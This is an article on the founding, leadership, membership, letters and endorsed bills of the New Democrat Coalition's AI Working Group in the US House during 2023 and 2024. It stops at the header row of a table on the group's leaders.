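# The New Democrat Coalition's AI Working Group: Founding, Leadership and Membership

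## Why the New Democrat Coalition set up an AI group in August 2023

The New Democrat Coalition is a voluntary group of center-left Democrats in the US House of Representatives. On August 15, 2023, it announced an Artificial Intelligence Working Group led by Representative Derek Kilmer of Washington state, who was already the coalition's vice chair for policy. The working group operated during the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. In the next Congress, an AI Task Force led by Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina took over the subject.

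Kilmer made the public case for the group in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). He argued that AI could transform health care, commerce and productivity but could also disrupt work, democracy and national security, and that lawmakers had a duty to write rules for it. The group also filled a gap, since none of the nine policy task forces the coalition had set up five months earlier dealt with technology.

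### What the coalition is and what it can do

The New Democrat Coalition's *About Us* describes its members as Democrats who favor economic growth, innovation and fiscal responsibility. The coalition had nearly 100 members when it launched the AI group, according to Fox News, and now has 116, according to its newsletter, the *New Dem Dispatch*.

Congress has hundreds of such groups, most with a far narrower focus. In a Congressional Research Service study, *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, Eckman (2023) sorts them into six types. The New Democrats fit the "intraparty" type, in which like-minded members of one party share information and work out legislative strategy on many subjects. Eckman notes that members can start such groups as needed, without passing a law or changing House rules. The same freedom lets a coalition add a policy group in the middle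 of a Congress.

Even the larger member organizations, which can pool staff and money from their members' offices, have "no statutory, legislative or oversight authority", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations' Handbook* (2023). The coalition appears among these organizations in the committee's *119th ECMO Reports*, a page of monthly filings for 2025.

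In the House, committees hold the formal authority to advance bills and compel testimony. Bills as a rule go to a committee before the full House considers them, and the committee need not act on them, according to the *Committees* chapter of *House Practice*, the House's procedural manual. Hearings are the committees' main formal way of gathering information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* explains, and House Rule XI governs both hearings and subpoenas. A coalition can endorse a bill or invite a chief executive to a meeting, but it cannot report the bill to the floor or compel the executive to attend.

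Lacking a committee's power gives a caucus some freedom. Committees must normally announce a hearing a week ahead and hold it in public, under the rules set out in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Those rules do not bind a caucus, so it can hold a private briefing whenever its members like.

The coalition could still use persuasion and its numbers, and in 2023 it used both. In its *2023 Year in Review*, the New Democrat Coalition (2023) reported nearly 100 member meetings, 89 endorsed bills and 15 letters. Most of the endorsements came in slates of 44 farm bills, 21 health bills and 14 energy bills. The coalition also gave early support to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the deal that ended that year's debt-ceiling crisis, and helped supply the Democratic votes to pass it. In November more than 40 members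 signed a letter asking for 23 provisions in the annual defense bill. By the coalition's count, the final text included 21 of them, in whole or in part. Some of those provisions might well have been included without the letter, but a coalition group on AI could hope for roughly this kind of influence.

### The task forces of 2023, and those of 2019

The coalition does most of its policy work through smaller groups it sets up for each Congress. On March 10, 2023, the New Democrat Coalition (2023) announced nine task forces, each with one chair and one to three vice chairs. The AI group, added in August, had the same structure but more leaders.

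| Policy body | Chair | Vice chairs when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change and Clean Energy | Scott Peters | 3 |
| Health Care, Substance Use, and Mental Health | Terri Sewell | 2 |
| Trade | Lizzie Fletcher | 2 |
| Immigration and Border Security | Greg Stanton | 2 |
| Affordable Housing | Norma Torres | 3 |
| Workforce Development | Kathy Manning | 2 |
| Economic Growth and Fiscal Responsibility | Chrissy Houlahan | 1 |
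| Farm Bill | Kim Schrier | 2 |
| National Security | Marilyn Strickland | 3 |
| Artificial Intelligence (August 2023) | Derek Kilmer | 5 |

The task forces were to meet experts and administration officials, endorse bills, recommend executive actions, look for Republican partners, and advise members and staff on messaging. Kilmer said at the launch that they would help members pass legislation in a divided Congress and lay the groundwork for the next Democratic majority. His remarks are transcribed in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Leaders Hold Press Conference Unveiling Nine New Policy Task Forces* (2023).

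Kilmer also explained the choice of subjects. Some followed bills that Congress was likely to pass anyway, such as the defense and farm bills, to which members could attach their own proposals. Others, such as housing costs, were issues that members kept hearing about in their districts. AI probably fit neither group in March 2023, since no large AI bill was advancing and none of the eight members who spoke at the press conference mentioned AI.

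This was a change from 2019, when Kilmer chaired the whole coalition and Democrats held the House. Roll Call's *New Democrats launch task forces* lists eight task forces for that Congress: climate change, future of work, health care, housing, infrastructure, national security, technology and trade. Each had three or four co-chairs of equal rank, 31 in all. Kilmer and Suzan DelBene, then vice chair for policy, said a survey of members had determined the subjects. Any member could take part in any task force.

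When the New Democrat Coalition published the Technology Task Force's goals, co-chair Darren Soto listed AI among its subjects, along with internet privacy, net neutrality and cryptocurrency. In October 2019 the coalition endorsed three technology measures, two of them on AI (New Democrat Coalition, 2019). Soto's AI JOBS Act would have required the Department of Labor to report on how AI would affect the workforce, and a resolution by Representative Brenda Lawrence supported ethical guidelines for developing AI. The third measure was DelBene's data privacy bill.

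So the August 2023 group was the coalition's first body devoted to AI, but the coalition had worked on the subject before. In the launch announcement, the coalition said it had held its first AI roundtable in 2019. The roundtable is harder to confirm than the endorsements. *NDC Year in Review* (Kilmer, 2019) covers the coalition's year at length, including the technology and AI bills and a public forum on housing, but does not mention an AI roundtable. Such a letter could easily leave out a small event, so the omission is only weak evidence against the claim.

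### The launch and its stated reasons

In his launch statement, Kilmer said AI could bring large gains but also "potential disruptions for workers, for democracy, and for national security." He said the group would work to understand AI's applications, assess their benefits and drawbacks, and propose policies to make the United States a world leader in both AI innovation and AI safety. The coalition said the group would work with the Biden administration, outside stakeholders and lawmakers of both parties in both chambers.

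The three risks on Kilmer's list help explain why the coalition might have wanted a new group instead of assigning AI to an existing one. Job losses would have fit the Workforce Development Task Force, and military uses the National Security Task Force, but no existing group covered elections or disinformation. Eckman lists scattered or unclear responsibility for a subject among the usual reasons for forming member groups. Kilmer did not make this argument, which is inferred from the organization chart.

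Kilmer was more specific on CNBC. The network's Emily Wilkins reported that one of his top priorities for the group would be making sure people know what AI has faked. In the transcript, *New Dem Vice Chair for Policy Talks to CNBC* (New Democrat Coalition, 2023), Kilmer also warned about disinformation and the misuse of advanced models, and said Congress had to "get smart and get smart fast." He planned to reintroduce a bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. Wilkins added that the group would look at protecting workers who might lose their jobs to the technology.

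The written announcement raised a general concern about democracy but did not mention deepfakes; Kilmer cited them as a specific threat. This focus continued in a letter to AI and social media executives that fall and an election bill in 2024, both of which dealt with deceptive AI content. The coalition's concern about displaced workers was older, going back at least to the AI JOBS Act and the Future of Work Task Force of 2019.

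Other members of the group had their own priorities. Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the vice chairs, told Fox News that his included safety, transparency, civil rights and suicide prevention. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted a Geneva Convention for AI in warfare and safeguards aimed at the most dangerous uses. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI* (2023) reported that Beyer backed a new federal regulator because he did not trust the companies to regulate themselves. But the coalition's announcement called for a "regulatory framework" without choosing one, and Reuters' *Moderate Democratic coalition creates AI working group* (2023) described the group's purpose as working out what restrictions, if any, to put on AI.

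### Why that summer

By August 2023, activity on AI in Washington had increased since the coalition chose its nine subjects and left AI out. Reuters reported the launch in the context of ChatGPT's surge in popularity, but OpenAI had released the chatbot in November 2022, more than three months before the coalition made that choice.

In July the White House had announced voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and other AI companies, including a promise to watermark AI-generated content. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had started a bipartisan effort to draft AI rules, and said in July that senators would hear from developers, executives and experts later in the year. The House was moving more slowly. Speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had arranged bipartisan learning sessions on AI for members, but McCarthy had told Fox News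 in April that lawmakers should gather information before drafting legislation. Fox News judged that an AI framework would be harder to pass in the House than in the Senate. The Washington Examiner expected various AI bills to await Congress in September, though Beyer told the paper that funding the government would probably come first.

As members of the minority party, the New Democrats could not change that order of business, but they could prepare. Kilmer had told reporters in March that this was partly what the task forces were for. The AI group could start educating its members at once, without help from the Republican majority. Its proposals would need Republican support, because the coalition wanted them to be bipartisan and only the majority could bring them to a vote.

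The New Democrat Coalition's *2023 Year in Review* said the group had launched in August with "two distinct goals": to hold events that would teach members and staff about AI's benefits and risks, and "eventually" to propose short- and long-term policies for Congress. These goals condense Kilmer's three jobs and put learning clearly first. The New Democrat Coalition (2024) repeated the passage the following July but dropped the word "eventually". By then the group was endorsing bills. The coalition's *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements*, issued in 2024, again described two objectives, and said that monthly meetings with experts allowed "candid discussions" and helped members see where legislation would be wise.

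### A tenth policy body under a different name

In the same year-end review, coalition chair Annie Kuster of New Hampshire wrote that the New Democrats had established "nine task forces and a working group". The coalition also listed the AI Working Group last of ten issue areas under the heading of policy task forces, so in practice it was the tenth task force.

Kuster also wrote that members had set to work establishing all ten groups "on day one". This is wrong for the AI group, which the coalition announced in mid-August, more than seven months after the Congress opened in January. It is also imprecise for the other nine, which date from March. The phrase reads like ordinary year-end promotion, but on its own it would mislead readers into thinking that AI was among the coalition's opening priorities for 2023.

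Neither Kilmer at the launch nor Kuster at the end of the year explained why the coalition formed a "working group" rather than a tenth "task force", and the coalition did not explain it in 2024 when it recounted the group's origins. The most likely reason is that the two terms were interchangeable. Eckman treats them as everyday names for the same sort of informal body, and the coalition did not rank them consistently. In the next Congress it reversed them, and the New Democrat Coalition's *Innovation & Technology* page places an AI Task Force inside a larger working group. It is less likely that the name was meant to suit a body that would study first and propose later, or to echo Schumer's effort, which Fox News also called a working group.

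The coalition did not say who proposed the AI group. Kilmer seems most likely to have done so, since he was in charge of policy and had chaired the coalition when it endorsed its AI bills in 2019, but the announcement would have been the same if other members or staff had requested the group. The press release also cannot establish private motives. Eckman observes that many members see such groups as serving electoral as well as policy goals, and Kuster had said in March that the task forces would build an agenda for a Democratic majority after the 2024 election.

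The group's staffing is just as unclear, because the coalition named no aides and no budget for it at the launch. The 2023 handbook requires organizations that pool staff to file a monthly list of employees with their titles and salaries, which the Committee on House Administration posts online. These lists can identify a coalition's employees, but they do not have to show which of them worked on AI.

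## Who led the group and who belonged to it, 2023 to 2024

When the New Democrat Coalition launched its AI Working Group in August 2023, it listed 23 members, nearly a quarter of the coalition: Kilmer as chair, five vice chairs and 17 others. The group was far larger than any of the coalition's nine task forces, which ranged from six members (Economic Growth and Fiscal Responsibility) to 14 (Climate Change and Clean Energy) in the full rosters released that April (New Democrat Coalition, 2023). Its size suggests wide interest in AI, though joining probably required little of a member.

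The table lists each member's district (WA-06 is Washington state's sixth) and any other coalition posts and task force seats they held in 2023. The last column marks members who also served on the bipartisan House AI task force, a separate body that House leaders created in February 2024.

| Member | District | Other coalition posts and task forces | Bipartisan House AI task force |
|---|---|---|---|
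| Derek Kilmer, chair | WA-06 | Vice chair for policy; Climate; Economic Growth | No |
| Don Beyer, vice chair | VA-08 | Trade (vice chair); Climate | Yes |
| Jeff Jackson, vice chair | NC-14 | National Security | No |
| Sara Jacobs, vice chair | CA-51 | National Security; Affordable Housing | Yes |
| Susie Lee, vice chair | NV-03 | Whip; Climate; Immigration | No |
| Haley Stevens, vice chair | MI-11 | Affordable Housing | Yes |
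| Nikki Budzinski | IL-13 | Freshman leadership representative; Health Care; Workforce | No |
| Yadira Caraveo | CO-08 | Health Care (vice chair); Farm Bill | No |
| Troy Carter | LA-02 | Climate; Health Care | No |
| Sean Casten | IL-06 | Climate (vice chair); Farm Bill | No |
| Angie Craig | MN-02 | None | No |
| Suzan DelBene | WA-01 | Chair emeritus; Trade | No |
| Valerie Foushee | NC-04 | Health Care; Affordable Housing | Yes |
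| Jim Himes | CT-04 | Trade | No |
| Steven Horsford | NV-04 | Affordable Housing | No |
| Chrissy Houlahan | PA-06 | Economic Growth (chair) | No |
| Glenn Ivey | MD-04 | None | No |
| Joe Morelle | NY-25 | Workforce | No |
| Seth Moulton | MA-06 | None | No |
| Brittany Pettersen | CO-07 | Health Care (vice chair); Affordable Housing | Yes |
| Kim Schrier | WA-08 | Farm Bill (chair); Climate | No |
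| Elissa Slotkin | MI-07 | None | No |
| Lori Trahan | MA-03 | Leadership member | No |

The members came from 15 states, and three were from Washington. Only one, Jacobs, was from California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, although eight other Californians sat on the coalition's task forces.

### The six leaders

The coalition did not say why it chose these six people. Its launch announcement lists their names and districts but not their committee seats or credentials, and its year-end reviews for 2023 and 2024 do not explain the choice either. The leaders' other work suggests some possible reasons.

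Kilmer's position is the easiest to explain. Coalition members elected four vice chairs in late 2022, and the New Democrat Coalition (2022) announced that December that Kilmer would handle policy. He was the only one of the four to chair a policy body himself. He also had experience with government technology. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, reported that he had chaired the House's select committee on modernizing Congress and was now the senior Democrat on the House Administration Subcommittee on Modernization. He warned in an interview with the site that Republican spending plans could leave upgrades to federal computer systems without money. He could press that point on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills. NADA, the car dealers' trade association, lists Kilmer, Lee and Morelle as members of that committee.

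Beyer had the deepest background in AI. The Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes him as a vice chair of the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and a former member of a bipartisan AI working group under Speaker McCarthy. He had spent eight years on the House Science Committee and was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, partly to inform his work in Congress.

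Jackson and Jacobs were the only people on the AI list who also sat on the coalition's National Security Task Force. The coalition may have wanted them for that reason, since Kilmer's launch statement named national security as one of three areas at risk. Jacobs was also one of the House Democratic caucus's leadership representatives.

Lee was already in the coalition's leadership as its whip. Her technology work included the REPORT Act, which requires online platforms to report child sex trafficking and grooming. The New Democrat Coalition (2024) reported in its May 10 newsletter that the House had passed the bill. Stevens's only coalition assignment in April 2023 was on the Affordable Housing Task Force, which has no clear link to AI. Her interest in AI is clearer from July 2024, when she led a visit to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that works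 on technical standards, including for AI.

The six held their first leadership meeting in mid-September 2023, about a month after the launch, to discuss members' priorities, according to a New Democrat Coalition newsletter (2023). *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation to Ensure Responsible Development* shows that all six were still in place in May 2024, when the group endorsed ten bills. The coalition listed the same chair and vice chairs in its review at the end of 2024, so the leadership appears to have stayed the same for the rest of the Congress.

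### Members with other coalition duties

Five of the 23 belonged to the coalition's leadership team: Kilmer, Lee, Budzinski, DelBene and Trahan. In its 2023 review, the coalition described a "10 Member Leadership Team" but listed 11 people. The count of 10 probably left out DelBene, who was chair emeritus, a title for a former chair. If so, only four of the 23 were on the team.

Six others led task forces, Houlahan and Schrier as chairs and Beyer, Caraveo, Casten and Pettersen as vice chairs. In all, 11 of the 23 already helped run the coalition or one of its policy bodies when they joined the AI group. Counting ordinary members, 18 of the 23 had a seat on at least one task force. Only Craig, Ivey, Moulton and Slotkin had neither a task force seat nor a leadership post.

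The AI group therefore drew mostly on people who were already active in the coalition, but some task forces were better represented than others. Six members came from the climate task force and five each from health care and housing. Only two came from Workforce Development (Budzinski and Morelle) and two from National Security (Jackson and Jacobs), although the subjects of these task forces were closest to the risks Kilmer had named. None of the chairs or vice chairs of those two task forces joined. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain them, but they fit the view that the coalition built the AI group separately rather than assembling it from the task forces nearest to the subject.

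According to the coalition, several members also held positions in the wider party. DelBene chaired the House Democrats' campaign committee, Trahan co-chaired their policy and communications committee, and Craig and Horsford sat on their Steering and Policy Committee. These positions gave the group easy access to party leaders, whether or not members used it to discuss AI.

### Five members on the bipartisan House AI task force

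On February 20, 2024, six months after the coalition launched its group, Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The roster from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) has 12 members from each party, with Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Five of the Democrats were also in the coalition's AI group: vice chairs Beyer, Stevens and Jacobs, along with Foushee and Pettersen. Kilmer and Susie Lee were not on the task force; the Lee on its roster is Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican.

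Johnson and Jeffries asked the bipartisan task force for a comprehensive report with principles, recommendations and bipartisan proposals, developed in consultation with House committees. They chose members to represent the committees that handle AI, and Johnson said the members had expertise in it. The coalition's working group drew its members from one wing of the Democratic Party and had no set report to deliver. Neither group could advance a bill itself, but the coalition's group could endorse bills under its own name without Republican agreement, while the task force had to find proposals that both parties could accept.

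The bipartisan task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) lists the same 24 names as the February roster, so five people still belonged to both the task force and the coalition's group.

The coalition's AI group supplied five of Jeffries's 12 appointees, but he could have picked them for reasons other than the coalition's influence. The Office of Valerie Foushee's *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024) presented Foushee's appointment in terms of the Science Committee, where she was the senior Democrat on the investigations and oversight subcommittee. Beyer had his own record on AI. Jeffries also appointed Ami Bera of California, who sat on the coalition's immigration task force but was not on its AI list. Members with relevant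 committee seats and an interest in AI were likely candidates for both bodies, which seems enough to explain the overlap.

### Who took part, and a possible 24th member

The coalition's membership list shows little about who did the work, and the coalition rarely published attendance. In its newsletter of May 10, 2024, the New Democrat Coalition reported that the AI group had met industry and civil society representatives to discuss privacy and consumer data, but it did not name any members who attended. Participation is especially hard to trace for the 17 members without a leadership title, some of whom may have attended every briefing while others may have been members in name only.

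The listed members did not necessarily agree about what Congress could do. The week the group launched, Beyer told Fox News he hoped it would help develop workable guardrails for AI. Moulton also expected the group to be productive but thought it would be "impossible for Congress to really stay ahead of AI."

The size of the group is also slightly uncertain. The New Democrat Coalition published 23 names, but six weeks later, on September 27, 2023, its *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Holds Roundtable with Carnegie Mellon University* (2023) referred to a "24-Member Working Group" and named only Kilmer and Lee. The coalition's year-end reviews do not settle the question, because they list only the group's leaders.

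Someone may have joined in those six weeks, or the coalition may have miscounted, as it seems to have done with its leadership team. A late arrival is slightly more likely, since the coalition had a published list of 23 to check against when it wrote "24". Sharice Davids of Kansas and Julia Brownley of California are possible candidates, though the evidence for either is thin. Neither was on the original list, but the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Visit National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024) says both joined Stevens and Jacobs on the 2024 visit. The coalition described all four as New Dem members and gave an AI Working Group title only to Stevens and Jacobs. An ordinary member of the group would have had no such title, so Davids or Brownley could have belonged to it, but both could equally have come as guests.

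Other members may have joined or left without an announcement, but no one had to leave the group because they left the House. The House Clerk's *Official List of Members of the House of Representatives* (2024), dated December 16, shows five vacant seats, none of which had belonged to any of the 23.

### Errors in the coverage

Some press reports gave figures that are much further off. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, called the AI group a "97-member group" and counted four vice chairs instead of five. The whole coalition had 97 members, as CIO Insider India's *Moderate Democratic Coalition Builds AI Working Group* correctly reported. The technology site Verdict made the opposite mistake and wrote that the coalition "will consist of" Kilmer and the five vice chairs. Reuters correctly named the chair and all five vice chairs on launch day.

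Lee represented Nevada's third district, in Las Vegas, but some sources put her in the second, which the Clerk's list shows was held by Republican Mark Amodei. The error probably began with the coalition. The launch announcement on its website now gives the right district, but *New Democrat Coalition Launches First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (Ellis, 2023), which closely followed the coalition's text, gave NV-02 two days after the launch, so the announcement may well have contained the error at first. Both of the coalition's year-end reviews put Lee in NV-03 on the leadership list and NV-02 on the AI list, which suggests that staff copied the AI entry from an early draft and never corrected it.

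## What its letters, meetings and endorsed bills show about who did the work

Between September 2023 and July 2024, the AI Working Group held a publicized briefing, sent two letters, endorsed ten bills and visited a federal standards agency. Kilmer led most of this work, and Stevens was the most visible of the five vice chairs. Most of the people who signed the letters were not on the coalition's published list of 23 members, so the list is a poor guide to who else did the work.

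### The first briefing and the letter to technology companies

On September 27, 2023, the group heard from faculty at Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center for Technology and Society. In a joint statement afterward, Kilmer and Susie Lee said members had discussed AI's opportunities and the three risks Kilmer had listed at the launch. The statement is the clearest public sign of Lee's part in the group's work. The New Democrat Coalition called the briefing the latest in a series but did not report what the faculty had recommended.

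Six weeks later the group took up deepfakes, the threat Kilmer had singled out on CNBC. On November 8, he and 29 other House Democrats wrote to the chief executives of 12 companies about deceptive "synthetic media", meaning realistic content that people create or alter, often with AI, to mislead. The companies were Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok and X. The lawmakers worried that better fakes and a polarized electorate would together spread disinformation before the 2024 election.

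The New Democrat Coalition (2023) published the full letter, which has five main questions for AI developers and eight for social media companies. The signatories asked developers how they identify and disclose deceptive content, what they forbid users to create, and whether they penalize users who break the disclosure rules. They asked social media companies how often such content appears, how widely it spreads, and how much of it comes from generative AI. They asked both groups whether they had rules for content about campaigns and elections. Kilmer is the only member quoted in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Chair Leads Letter* (2023).

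Replies to the letter were due by December 8, and at least some companies seem to have sent them. In July 2024 the New Democrat Coalition said the group had reviewed the responses over several months and used them to inform its approach. The Coalition did not say which companies had answered or what members had learned, and it does not appear to have published the replies.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia handled a similar inquiry more openly. In May 2024 he asked companies how they were carrying out the Tech Accord, an industry agreement on AI content meant to deceive voters. That August he released answers from 19 companies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Ten of the 19 had also received Kilmer's letter. For example, Google described its disclosure rules for election ads with synthetic content, and Amazon said it watermarked its image generator's output. The companies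 may well have told the New Democrats much the same, but without the replies to Kilmer's letter, readers cannot check how those answers shaped the group's later work.

### The letter to the White House

Stevens and Kilmer led the second letter, which they and 38 colleagues sent on March 26, 2024, to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (New Democrat Coalition, 2024). The letter supported President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The signatories wanted the office to focus on hiring and training AI staff for the government, retraining workers whose jobs AI would change, and bringing a wider range of people into the field. They cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that 40% of jobs worldwide, and nearly 60% in advanced economies, would be exposed to AI.

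The letter has six main questions, though MeriTalk's Cate Burgan counted nearly two dozen. Members asked which roles the government's AI hiring drive most needed to fill, how the office would work with labor organizations, and how rural areas would share in the benefits. They also argued that agencies needed full funding to attract and keep skilled staff. Kilmer had made a similar argument about federal computer systems.

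The letter has 40 signatures, which matches Burgan's count, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers seek details on Biden administration’s AI workforce efforts* gave the number as 38. The lower figure probably comes from the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem AI Working Group Leads Letter on Biden Admin’s Executive Order* (2024), which said that Stevens and Kilmer "led 38 Members" and so left out the two leaders. In November, the coalition had said that Kilmer led 30 New Dems, but that count included him.

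Stevens and Kilmer said they looked forward to reviewing the administration's responses. The coalition does not appear to have published any, and it mentioned the letter but no response when it summarized the group's work that July.

### Who signed the letters

Both letters had more signatories than the working group had members. Eighteen of the 30 people who signed in November were on the membership list, but only 14 of the 40 who signed in March were. Of the 49 people who signed at least one letter, 29 were not on the list, so the leaders must have sought signatures beyond the group. Signing takes little effort, and most signatories probably did not help draft the letters. The letters are therefore better evidence of support across the coalition than of who worked on AI.

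Of the 23 listed members, 12 signed both letters and eight signed one. Budzinski, Morelle and Slotkin signed neither, although Slotkin cosponsored one of the bills the group later endorsed. Foushee, who would lead the AI Task Force in the next Congress, signed both letters.

The signatures also show some interest from the National Security and Workforce Development task forces, whose leaders had not joined the AI group. Marilyn Strickland, the National Security chair, signed both letters, and Kathy Manning, the Workforce Development chair, signed the one on jobs.

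The letters do not show who the possible 24th member is. Nine people outside the published list signed both letters, including Strickland and the coalition's chair, Annie Kuster. Any of the nine could have joined the group late. Sharice Davids and Julia Brownley, the two candidates suggested by the visit to the standards agency, signed neither letter. That counts slightly against them, though three listed members also signed neither.

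### The ten endorsed bills

On May 23, 2024, the group endorsed ten bills, each with at least one Republican cosponsor, though four had only one. The New Democrat Coalition named an "NDC sponsor" for each bill, and six bills had a lead sponsor on the 2023 membership list. Most of the outcomes in the last column come from *Jobs of the Future Act of 2023* (2023) and other bill pages on the tracking site Congress Docket.

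| Bill | Subject | Coalition's named sponsor | On the 2023 list | Furthest step by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3369, AI Accountability Act | Federal study of ways to hold AI systems accountable | Josh Harder | No | Committee approval |
| H.R. 4498, Jobs of the Future Act | Report on AI and the US workforce | Darren Soto, with Lisa Blunt Rochester | No | Remained in committee |
| H.R. 4755, Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act | Research on technology that protects personal data | Haley Stevens | Yes | Passed the House |
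| H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | Shared data and computing for AI research | Don Beyer | Yes | Committee approval |
| H.R. 5808, Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Task force on AI in financial services | Brittany Pettersen | Yes | Remained in committee |
| H.R. 6791, AI Literacy Act | Grants for teaching about AI | Lisa Blunt Rochester | No | Remained in committee |
| H.R. 7123, QUIET Act | Disclosure of AI in robocalls and robotexts | Eric Sorensen | No | Remained in committee |
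| H.R. 8309, Global Internet Freedom Act | State Department reports on internet freedom | Sara Jacobs | Yes | Remained in committee |
| H.R. 8353, Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Voluntary guidelines for election offices | Chrissy Houlahan | Yes | Remained in committee |
| H.R. 8384, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Derek Kilmer | Yes | Remained in committee |

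The group does not seem to have written these bills together. Members had introduced four of them before the group existed, starting with Harder's in May 2023. Jacobs, Houlahan and Kilmer, who were all on the list, introduced the three newest in the same month as the endorsement. That timing may mean members prepared some bills with the endorsement in mind, but the coalition said only that its members had developed AI legislation during the Congress and that the group wanted to support it.

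The Hill's *New Democrat Coalition backs slate of AI bills* distinguished bills that would order studies or support research from those that would directly set requirements for the use of AI. Only two of the ten clearly set such requirements, Sorensen's on robocalls and Kilmer's on elections, and both deal with deception. The others would mostly have produced reports, guidelines, research or training. This was a cautious start for a group that had promised a regulatory framework, though bills like these were also easier to pass in a Republican House.

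Two of the ten bills, Stevens's on privacy and Jacobs's on internet freedom, are only loosely about AI, and the coalition's summaries of them do not mention it. Jacobs's office connected her bill to AI in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Maria Salazar Introduce Bipartisan Global Internet Freedom Act* (2024), saying that governments and others were using AI to spread disinformation and make online censorship more efficient.

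### Kilmer's election bill

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main law on federal campaign finance. According to BillTrack50 (2024), it would have banned people from knowingly distributing AI-generated audio, images or video that give a materially false picture of a federal candidate, if they did so to influence an election or solicit money. It exempted news media, satire and parody. Candidates depicted in such content could have gone to court to stop its distribution or seek damages.

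This bill was stronger than the one Kilmer had promised on CNBC, which would only have required a government report on deepfakes. He introduced the stronger bill on May 14, 2024, nine days before the group endorsed it, and it went to the House Administration Committee. Kilmer sat on that committee, but Republicans controlled its agenda. Congress Docket's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) lists no further action.

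The Senate version got further. Its sponsors included Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Josh Hawley, and the Senate Rules Committee approved it the week before the endorsement. LegiScan's *US HB8384* (2024) lists its last action as placement on the Senate's calendar on May 15, which made it eligible for a floor vote.

### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act had by far the most cosponsors of the ten bills, with 55, including eight Republicans. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared service that gives researchers free or low-cost data and computing power. Developing AI can require more computing than many universities can afford. The resource had been running as a pilot since January 2024, and the bill would have added a program office and a steering committee under the White House science director, according to Tech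 Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). Researchers would also have used the resource to test ways of making AI trustworthy.

The bill's formal sponsor was Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, as LegiList's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) shows. Beyer was a leading supporter, and the coalition probably named him to credit one of its own members. People on the membership list therefore formally sponsored five of the ten bills, not six.

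The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Google and IBM. The committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on September 11, 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

### What became of the bills

None of the ten became law before the Congress ended in January 2025. Stevens's privacy bill got furthest. It passed the House 354 to 36 on April 29, 2024, then stopped in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*. Harder's bill cleared the Energy and Commerce Committee 50 to 0 in July 2023 but never got a floor vote, as ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) show.

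Both of those votes came before the endorsement, so it could not have influenced them. Of the ten bills, only the CREATE AI Act appears to have advanced in the House afterward, more likely because of its many cosponsors and industry backing than because of the coalition's support.

At least six of the bills returned in the next Congress:

- **CREATE AI Act:** Republican Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the bipartisan House AI task force, reintroduced it with Beyer in March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists eight of the AI group's original 23 members among its sponsors. The Science Committee approved it by 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026.
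- **Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act:** Senators reintroduced it in March 2025, and a House version followed that September, according to The Lobby's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025).
- **AI Accountability Act:** Harder reintroduced it on February 27, 2025 (U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2025)).
- **Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act:** Pettersen reintroduced it the same day, with Harder among the cosponsors (U.S. Congress' *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025)).
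- **QUIET Act:** Sorensen announced its return in Rep. Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on AI Robocalls* (2025). A House subcommittee later included it in a hearing on illegal robocalls.
- **Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act:** Klobuchar introduced a Senate version in July 2025 (U.S. Congress' *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025)).

### The leaders' visible work

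In July 2024, Stevens led the last of the group's publicized events, a visit to NIST, the standards agency. She and three colleagues toured the campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and asked the agency's experts about AI infrastructure, regulation, and uses in manufacturing and medicine. The coalition did not mention Kilmer among the visitors, so the visit is the best evidence that a vice chair sometimes ran the group's work without him.

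| Leader | November 2023 letter | March 2024 letter | Other public work for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
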